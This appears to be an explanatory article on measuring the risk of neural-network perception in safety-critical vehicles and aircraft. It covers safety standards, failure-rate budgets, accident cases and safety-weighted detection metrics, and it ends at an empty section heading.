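# Measuring the risk of learned models in safety-critical physical systems and defining where they are safe to use

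## Learned models in physical systems and what risk means

A learned model is a software component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from a written specification. Engineers increasingly build these models into cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, trains and robots, in which software senses and controls physical processes. The model most often handles perception. For example, it may estimate from a camera image that a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, and other software then acts on that estimate. No learned model is right every time, so anyone deploying one has to work out how often its errors will hurt people and in what conditions that figure holds.

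Automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a collision is imminent, is a convenient first case because the task is simple and the equipment is now almost universal. In *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported that 20 manufacturers had completed a pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. Versions that respond to pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The effect is negligible on dark roads, where most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

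### From the sensor to the road

Researchers had few complete systems of this sort whose internals they could study. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, therefore built one, SMIRK, and published all of it. It runs only in a simulator, but the route from sensor to brake is easy to follow. A radar detects an object ahead, and a small program computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speeds and directions. If that time is under four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which marks any pedestrian it detects. If it detects one, and the image and the object pass two further checks, the brake controller applies full braking.

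In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe the general pattern as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. SMIRK's planning is little more than a rule about when to brake. A self-driving car's planner also has to predict where other road users are going and choose a path among them.

An error in SMIRK's network can do harm in two ways. If the network misses a person in the car's path, the car does not brake. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of this as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. If the network mistakes a traffic cone or an animal for a person, the car brakes hard unnecessarily, which they call ghost braking. This can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. A more sensitive detector is therefore not necessarily safer, because it misses fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking.

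A correct detection does not guarantee a good outcome. In one simulated test, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The network recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and the system commanded the brakes, but the car still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. The short distance explains only part of this, because a car decelerating at 8 m/s² from the first moment would have slowed to between 3 and 4 metres per second by the time it reached the pedestrian. The brake command came at the same instant as the radar's warning, so something other than the camera model caused the delay.

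A fatal crash shows how an error can spread through a longer chain. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test vehicles struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and she was not near one. Its label for her alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Under the first two labels, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the car's direction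 rather than cross its path.

Even then the car might still have braked, though late. But Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control because it feared the car would behave erratically. It relied on the human operator to intervene, and KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that the system had no function for alerting her. The wrong label was lethal only in combination with the prediction rule, the disabled emergency braking and the lack of an alert to the operator.

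### Hazard, failure and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car that keeps driving towards a pedestrian it has not detected is in a hazardous state, but the driver may look up or the pedestrian may jump back before anyone is hurt. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so engineers can compare rare catastrophes and frequent small injuries on one scale. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk, which can never be zero, is below the level that society tolerates in that context.

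A *demand* is one occasion on which the model must give a correct output for the system to stay safe. In SMIRK, a demand occurs each time the radar reports an object less than four seconds away. The network must then answer correctly, whether the object is a person or a cone. A *failure* is a wrong answer that matters for safety, and the *failure rate* is the probability of a failure per demand, per hour or per mile.

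The unit used to measure risk matters a good deal. Suppose a car meets 50 demands a year and its model fails on one in 10,000. The owner can expect one failure in 200 years, but a fleet of a million such cars will produce 5,000 failures a year, some of which will injure people. If the same cars move from country roads to a city centre, the failure rate per demand may stay the same while the rate per mile multiplies, because the cars meet more demands in each mile.

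The National Academies compare two error rates that are measured in different units. An error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whereas critical subsystems may have to achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The first figure is a share of images and the second describes a whole subsystem, usually over an hour of operation, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful. The gap is still too large for any change of units to close, and the Academies conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it either. The rest of the system therefore has to tolerate errors from the perception component.

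KQED quoted the NTSB's finding that all aspects of the Tempe car's system "were operating normally", with no faults or diagnostic messages. The case illustrates the difference between a fault and a *functional insufficiency*. A fault is a corroded connector, a dead sensor or a bug that makes a program depart from its specification. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design that causes a hazard even though every part works as built. Rueß and Burton point out that safety engineering for electronics grew up around malfunctions. Analysts listed the ways each component could fail and traced how each failure would spread. This method has no failure to trace when every component works as specified.

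Production cars probably provide an example. In the clothing study, IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much like a road worker's, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down under any of the lighting conditions. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS tested whole cars and does not know why two of them failed, so the cause may be a learned model, the camera or the way the car combines its sensor data. Detection also failed in some tests by the motoring association AAA. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal, reports that the effects of high-visibility clothing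 at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

The safety argument for conventional software starts from a written specification of what the program must do. Programmers implement the specification, and reviewers and testers check the code against it. Rueß and Burton note that certification regimes expect the specification to be correct and complete before operation begins. Engineers cannot write such a specification for a pedestrian detector because nobody can state in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is why they use a learned model.

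The training data serve as the model's specification. The National Academies observe that such a specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. SMIRK's written requirements, for example, include identifying pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but the data used to train its network contain three human figures from a simulator's catalogue. The data also have to show what is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues found that the network could distinguish people from simple solids only after they added images of cylinders to the training set. A reviewer could not have found this fault by reading the code, because it lay in the training data.

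SMIRK cannot be tested on every possible image. Its camera delivers 752 by 480 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so the number of possible images has about 869,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, but nobody can list the meaningful ones either. Safety therefore rests on an assumption of smoothness. In the National Academies' informal description, an input that lies between training examples should get an output that lies between theirs. But in spaces as large as those of images, a new input almost never lies between the training examples in the geometric sense, according to a result cited in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). A model that works on new photographs is extrapolating. It often does so very well, but engineers know this from measurement and cannot derive it from the training set.

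Detectors attach a confidence score to each output. SMIRK, for example, reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.448, a threshold its developers chose on validation data. But the score is not a reliable warning of mistakes, because the same parameters produce both the score and the detection, and whatever corrupts the detection can also inflate the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes such a failure in an aircraft, in which the image looks valid and the model's output is confident, but the internal features the model normally relies on are absent. A model can also rely on the wrong features. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

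### Four sets of inputs

When people describe a model as safe "within its limits", as they often do, they can mean any of four different sets of inputs, and treating these sets as one causes much confusion.

| Set | What determines it | How well anyone can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The designers' declaration of where the system should work | It is a written text, though sensors may not be able to measure every condition in it |
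| Training distribution | The process that produced the training data | The samples are available, but the boundary around them is vague |
| Model scope | The inputs on which this particular model is in fact correct | Only input by input, where someone knows the right answer |
| Safe operating region | The evidence that the model meets its safety requirement | As well as the evidence allows |

SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: single-lane rural asphalt, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The training distribution is harder to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs by increasing factors, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but no step in that series marks where the images stop resembling the training data.

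Model scope has an exact definition, which the same authors supply. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, $f(x)$ the model's output for an input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer, then the scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

Retraining the model changes the set. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses "model scope" differently, for inputs that activate the right internal features.)

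The training distribution and the model scope overlap heavily but are not identical. Guérin and colleagues' classifier labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship, although the photograph came from the test set that accompanies the training data. It correctly labelled a photograph of a cat that had been brightened by a factor of four, far outside normal conditions. It also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 training images, so even some of those were outside its scope.

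SMIRK, a pedestrian detection system, also performed better on one kind of pedestrian missing from its training data than on another kind included in it. The training data contained no children, yet the system detected 99.4% of the images of children within 80 metres. The data did include partly visible pedestrians entering or leaving the picture, but the network found only 78% of those in one test set and 84% in another. Simulated children arguably differ too little from simulated adults to count as outside the distribution, but this is hard to decide when the distribution's boundary is vague.

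The declared ODD can be just as poor a guide. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined the ODD mainly as a cone of permitted approach positions and angles, found that only 64% of the training images in a public dataset lay inside it, and trained the model only on those. The shares of errors they report on 2,212 test images imply that the model was right on about 80% of the images inside the cone and about 78% of those outside. The cone was a sensible description of a normal landing, but it was almost no help in predicting where this model would fail.

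A safety argument needs the safe operating region, which is different from the model scope. A requirement tolerates some failures, so a region can satisfy it while containing inputs on which the model is wrong. Borg and colleagues allowed the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In the independent verification it missed 0.18%, or 165 images. It also missed 165 partly visible pedestrians, which was 16% of that group. The equal counts suggest that nearly all the close-range misses were of partly visible pedestrians. Whether "within 50 metres" is a safe region thus depends on how often people step in from the edge of the picture, and on whether the requirement has to hold for them separately.

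To support a safety claim for the pedestrian brake, engineers therefore have to answer a series of questions. How many injuries will society accept from such cars, and what failure rate does that allow the model? Which of the model's errors count towards that rate? How much testing or driving does it take to estimate the rate, and how can engineers find failures too rare to turn up by chance? The answers hold only in certain conditions, so engineers must specify those conditions, measure where within them the model performs well enough and, where the mathematics permits, prove that it does. The car then needs a way to detect that it has left those conditions and a safe response to an alarm, and engineers need evidence that the detector prevents more harm than it causes. If experience on the road shows that the boundary of those conditions was wrong, engineers must revise it.

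## From a tolerable accident rate to a requirement on the model

Before testing the network in a pedestrian brake, engineers have to decide how often it may be wrong. They first set the amount of harm that is tolerable, then list the hazards that could cause harm, give each hazard a share of that amount, and divide each share among the parts of the system.

The arithmetic is simplest in commercial aviation. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divides the objective equally among them, which gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours. According to Sassofia (2024), a training firm, the European guidance for large aeroplanes sets the same upper limit for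 a catastrophic failure condition. The limit applies to each failure condition, though people sometimes quote it as the target for a whole aircraft. Both the round figure of 100 and the equal division are assumptions.

Under the guidance, designers must also assume that any single element fails during a flight, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft must survive the failure. A model that locates the runway is presumably such an element, so it would need a backup even if its developers could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The US counterpart, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes acceptable ways of showing compliance and lets manufacturers propose others.

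### Finding and rating the hazards

Carmakers get their list of hazards from a formal analysis. In the sequence the National Academies describe, analysts identify the hazards and their causes, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, devise mitigations, and write safety requirements with a way to verify each. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) points out that a mitigation can introduce new risks by failing, so analysts have to weigh those too. For instance, automatic braking reduces the risk from inattentive drivers but introduces the risk of ghost braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

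The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, sets the rules for this analysis in road vehicles. Analysts describe what the function should do and list the ways it could misbehave, such as not braking, braking late or braking without cause. They combine each misbehaviour with a driving situation to get a hazardous event, for example full braking without cause at 70 km/h with a lorry close behind. They then rate the event on three scales.

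| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E), as a share of operating time | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of people involved can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. ISO lists the combinations in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

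Suppose analysts rate the ghost braking in front of the lorry S3, E3 and C3. The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. A failure to brake for a pedestrian on a country road might get S3, E2 and C2, because few people walk there and an attentive driver would usually brake. That gives ASIL A. Even if the network were identical, the same failure in a driverless taxi in a city centre would get S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D, because people cross in front of the car all day and nobody can take over.

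Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the level determines how rigorous and independent the development and assurance work must be. At ASIL A, for example, engineers may review a design in an informal walkthrough, while higher levels call for formal inspections. ISO also lets engineers split a level between redundant parts. Two headlights that each meet ASIL A can together meet ASIL B if no single cause can put out both.

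### Levels with probabilities attached

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), each with its own band of failure rates. The unit for the failure rate depends on how often the system has to act. A low-demand system, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, acts no more than once a year.

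| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) does not allow a target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety system. These limits are the lower ends of the SIL 4 bands, and IEC regards them as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. ISO provides no conversion between ASIL D and SIL 3, although commercial publications often equate the two.

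### Hazards when nothing has broken

Analysts who apply ISO 26262 assume that the function is safe as intended, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies. In that standard's accident model, an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun or an unusual road sign. Foreseeable misuse also counts as a trigger, so developers have to consider a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well.

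ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Developers confirm that the system copes | Nobody needs to act, though testing will reveal some of them |
| Hazardous | Developers improve the system, restrict its use or hand control to the driver, then evaluate the remaining risk | Developers search for these scenarios and estimate the risk from those they have not found |

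The dummy in reflective strips shows how a scenario moves between the cells. Unless the manufacturers had already found the problem, a road worker on a dark road was an unknown hazardous scenario for the Honda and the Mazda until IIHS ran its tests. The tests did not make the cars safer, but the hazard is now known, so the manufacturers can collect data on it or change the sensors.

Some hazardous scenarios always remain undiscovered, so developers cannot promise to remove them all. They have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

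### Choosing the tolerable rate

An acceptance criterion is the test that the remaining risk has to pass. ISO's 2021 draft of the same standard allows many kinds of criteria and leaves the figures to the developer. A developer could set a maximum number of incidents per hour, or derive a limit on accidents per kilometre from traffic statistics. The criterion can also be physical. For a lane-keeping system that sometimes steers when it should not, the draft suggests comparing the unwanted steering with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

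Aviation regulators favour an absolute rate. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also give an indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Engineers can divide such a rate among hazards and components, and it is the same for every manufacturer. But a strict rate could bar a car that is safer than the drivers it would replace.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated that allowing automated cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it while driving worse than most sober people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. Automated cars and human drivers also have to be compared on the same kinds of road, since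 motorways are much safer per mile than city streets.

British safety regulators have long defended a different principle, that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A developer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If another month of data collection would halve the number of missed pedestrians, the developer has to collect the data, even if the car already outperforms human drivers. ALARP prevents a company from stopping at a target it could easily beat, but it doesn't give engineers a number to divide among components. In practice they need a maximum acceptable risk, which may come from human accident statistics, and can apply ALARP below it.

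All the numerical criteria share a weakness, because an average can improve while some people become less safe. For example, if human drivers in a region kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 35 pedestrians, switching to automated cars would cut total deaths by a quarter but raise pedestrian deaths by three-quarters, and the pedestrians never chose to use the cars. Automatic braking for pedestrians is a milder case, since people on dark roads get almost none of the benefit. A separate limit for each exposed group would reveal such a shift, but it would require more evidence, because each group accounts for only part of the data.

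### Working down to the network

Suppose, for illustration, that society tolerates one collision in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, from cars that fail to brake for a pedestrian. For comparison, the United States has slightly more than one road death of any kind per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 mph, that is three or four deaths in 10 million hours, so the tolerated collision rate for this hazard is about 3% of the present death rate.

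Suppose also that a car has 0.01 dangerous encounters per hour, or one in 100 hours, and that every failure to brake ends in a collision. The allowed probability of failure per encounter is then

$$p_{\text{system}} = \frac{10^{-8} \text{ per hour}}{10^{-2} \text{ encounters per hour}} = 10^{-6}.$$

A network that has to achieve this alone may miss one encounter in a million. Now add an independent backup, perhaps a radar that can trigger the brakes without the camera, which fails in one out of 1,000 such cases. A collision requires both to fail, so

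$$p_{\text{model}} = \frac{p_{\text{system}}}{p_{\text{backup}}} = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-3}.$$

The network may now fail in one encounter out of 1,000. Testers can hope to demonstrate that rate, though how much testing it takes is a separate problem. On the IEC scale, the target for the whole function is at the strict end of SIL 3, and the network's share, one failure in 100,000 hours, is at the loose end of SIL 1.

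Both inputs, the frequency of dangerous encounters and the backup's failure rate, may be wrong. If the car moves to a city where dangerous encounters are ten times as frequent, the network's allowed failure rate falls to one in 10,000 encounters. The backup's failure rate has to be its rate in the encounters where the network fails, which may be much higher than its overall rate. If fog affects both sensors and the backup fails in one in ten of the encounters where the network fails, the network's allowed failure rate is only one in 100,000.

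Ghost braking needs a budget of its own, and ISO's draft includes a worked example of an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking. Suppose the car passes ten harmless objects an hour that could fool the network, one ghost braking in 100 causes a serious crash, and the tolerable rate is again 10⁻⁸ per hour. The system may then brake wrongly for one object in 10 million:

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{10 \times 0.01} = 10^{-7}.$$

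If either the camera or the radar can trigger the brakes, the backup tightens the limit on the network's false alarms, because both sensors' false alarms count toward the same allowance. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but a miss by either one could then cause a collision. On these numbers, the backup allows the network to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, but the network must mistake fewer than one cone in 10 million for a person.

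### Requirements on a learned component

A permitted failure rate is only part of a requirement. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers how to turn a safety requirement on the vehicle into requirements on its AI components. It relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the hazard analysis and extends both. Engineers specify the inputs the component must handle, limit the output errors that matter for safety, and choose metrics and thresholds. They also write requirements for the datasets and check the data against them. For the pedestrian brake, "miss no more than one in 1,000" might apply to adults and children within a stated range of distances and light levels, and the training data might need a minimum number of images of people in reflective clothing.

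ISO does not supply the limits, because it considers the uses of AI too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed requirements to be possible. Developers must instead write an assurance argument for each project, explaining why their evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) applies a similar idea to whole vehicles that operate without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. When the first edition appeared in 2020, safety researcher Philip Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product". A developer could therefore follow UL 4600 with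 a poorly chosen failure rate, and an assessor guards against this by challenging the argument.

Most of these documents are due for replacement. As of December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current, but IEC closed voting on its successor on 13 November. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is also current, and in October ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of the next edition. ISO has a working draft of a successor to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, and in February it marked the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. The latest edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023.

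### Whether an integrity level measures anything

A common objection to integrity levels is that they prescribe the rigour of a process and do not measure how often a model fails. The IEC draft supports this objection, stating that the probability of systematic failures, which come from design flaws, "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets developers claim the failure rate for a level if they have met all the requirements. ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets per hour, but for random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out.

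A network's mistakes are systematic, since a network that misses a pedestrian in an image will normally miss them again when given the same image. If a developer labelled such a network SIL 3, the failure rate implied by that label would be based on the development process, not on measurement. IEC bases its measures against systematic faults on industrial experience, mostly with hand-written software. Code reviews catch programming errors, but there is little reason to think they reduce the number of missed pedestrians by a known factor.

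Defenders of the levels can reply that the levels are mainly meant to match effort to danger, and that this effort matters for learned models too. A measured failure rate would be hard to trust without a careful process to catch problems such as mislabelled images, test data that have leaked into the training set, or a camera driver that swaps two colour channels.

The reply justifies the process but not the number, and IEC partly concedes this in its draft. The draft sorts AI software into classes and applies IEC 61508 unchanged only to Class I, for which existing safety standards are adequate. Class II also has to meet the requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, one part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026. IEC's draft does not extend IEC 61508 to Class III software, although engineers can still assign a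 SIL to the hardware that runs it. A deep network that detects pedestrians can hardly belong to Class I. Its developers would therefore need to follow the process that the integrity level prescribes and, separately, provide evidence that the network fails in no more than one encounter out of 1,000.

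## Counting the errors that can cause harm

Developers usually test a detector on recorded images or laser scans in which people have labelled every object. The standard scores count the objects it finds and misses, but not the encounters in which it fails, so a developer cannot compare these scores with a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters. A harmless miss also affects the scores as much as a lethal one.

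*Precision* is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that it finds. With $TP$ correct reports, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed objects,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

A report counts as correct if its box matches the labelled box closely enough. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, required an IoU of 70%. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. *Average precision* (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$,

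$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

and *mean average precision* (mAP) is the average of AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

Suppose a test set contains 500 cars and 500 pedestrians, and two detectors raise no false alarms. The first misses ten parked cars, each 50 metres away in a neighbouring lane. The second misses ten pedestrians, each 10 metres ahead in the car's path. Both have a precision of 100%, a recall of 99% and an mAP of 0.99, but only the second detector's misses are likely to cause a death.

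Errors of position raise the same problem. A box that places a 4.5-metre car 0.6 metres too near or too far has an IoU of 0.76. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated car's planner the true positions of all objects and then added errors. When every object within 20 metres was shifted by 0.6 metres, mAP was 83.2 for shifts towards the car and 83.3 for shifts away from it. The driving score, which combines collisions with other measures, was 0.928 with no error, 0.935 for shifts towards the car and 0.858 for shifts away. Rotating the objects by 45 degrees left mAP at its maximum of 100 but reduced the driving score to 0.654.

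### Weighting errors by danger

The simplest correction gives each object $i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes a weighted recall,

$$\text{recall}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the detector finds the object and 0 if it does not. If the weight is one divided by the distance, missing a pedestrian at 10 metres costs five times as much as missing a parked car at 50 metres. But distance alone is a crude guide, because a person standing on the pavement behind the car gets a large weight too.

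*Time to collision* (TTC) also takes speed into account. It is the distance $R$ divided by the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{R}{\Delta v}.$$

A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead has a TTC of two seconds. *EPSM* (2025) describes a simulated case in which such information matters. A perception system failed to detect a car approaching from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, a safety score for that car fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

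Time to collision (TTC) is the time until impact if speeds stay constant. A car following five metres behind another at the same speed therefore has an infinite TTC, although it will crash if the leader brakes hard. Someone also has to choose the TTC below which an object counts as critical. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that braking distance requires no such choice, since an object is critical if the car could not stop before reaching it.

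Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure danger by how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_{\text{react}})},$$

where $t_{\text{react}}$ is the system's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a car must brake at 2.5 m/s² for a pedestrian 50 metres ahead and at 7.3 m/s² for one 20 metres ahead. At 10 metres it would need more than 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver.

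A missed object can be scored by the hardest braking it would have required while undetected, and a phantom object by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. These scores can reverse a ranking based on error counts. On one dataset, the detection system AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking.

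Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for criticality. Not all of the errors above the thresholds are dangerous, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, not to certify a system.

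### Who sets the severity weights

Developers can also weight each kind of error by the harm it tends to cause. If $p_k$ is the probability of error type $k$ in an encounter and $s_k$ is its severity, the expected harm per encounter is $\sum_k p_k s_k$. This requires deciding how much one kind of harm counts relative to another. Suppose that in the same test one detector misses two pedestrians and causes 100 ghost brakings, while another misses one pedestrian and causes 250 ghost brakings. If a missed pedestrian counts as much as 100 ghost brakings, the first detector is better, with a total harm equivalent to 300 ghost brakings against 350 for the second. If a missed pedestrian counts as much as 200, the second is better, with 450 against 500.

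Assigning a single severity to each error type also assumes that the error has roughly the same consequences each time. Analysts who follow ISO 26262 instead rate the same error separately for each driving situation. The National Academies propose datasets that divide a task into scenarios and list how severe the harm is in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk tolerable across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs.

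Researchers choose the weights in published metrics. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) weights all object classes equally, on the grounds that a car should avoid hitting anything. In a commercial project, the manufacturer usually chooses the weights, although pedestrians and the occupants of following cars bear much of the risk. Setting separate limits for misses and ghost braking removes the need to weight one against the other, because a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other.

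### From frames to encounters

A camera captures many frames of the same pedestrian, and failing to detect the pedestrian in one of them rarely matters. An encounter counts as one demand on the network, however many frames it lasts. Engineers need to know how the misses cluster to convert a miss rate per frame into a failure rate per encounter.

Suppose that a pedestrian is in view for ten frames, that the car hits them only if the network misses all ten, and that the network misses each frame with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is

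$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the network misses either every frame or none, it is 0.1, or one in ten. With a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters, the same network beats the requirement by a factor of ten million in the first case and misses it by a factor of 100 in the second.

A simple model covers the cases in between. Let $p$ be the probability of missing the first frame and $r$ the probability that another miss follows a miss. Then

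$$P(\text{all ten missed}) = p\,r^{9}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the network meets the limit only if $r$ is below about 0.6. Even this model is optimistic if some pedestrians are much harder to detect than others. If 1% of pedestrians wear clothing in which the network never detects them, at least 1% of encounters fail, however scattered the other misses are.

Real misses cluster because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes a miss in one frame is likely to cause one in the next. Kaul and colleagues describe a vehicle in the test car's own lane that the detector BEVFusion failed to match for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 labelled frames. On that dataset BEVFusion missed 44% of cars and 70% of trucks. If misses were independent, the probability of 160 in a row would be about $10^{-25}$ even at the 70% rate.

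The number of misses that causes harm also depends on the software that follows the detector. Schreier and colleagues passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. This suppresses brief phantoms, but if a single miss restarts the count, the planner never receives an object that the detector misses in every fourth frame, even though the detector's recall is 75%. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that in simulated motorway driving, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The vehicle had reappeared before the crash, but the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

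A better measure is therefore how often the car fails to brake when it has to. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares perception systems this way in 465 simulated drives each. Each system had only two to eight preventable collisions, too few to separate the systems reliably. Missed braking episodes gave a clearer result, since the best system had significantly fewer of them than two of the others.

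### Scoring the change in the plan

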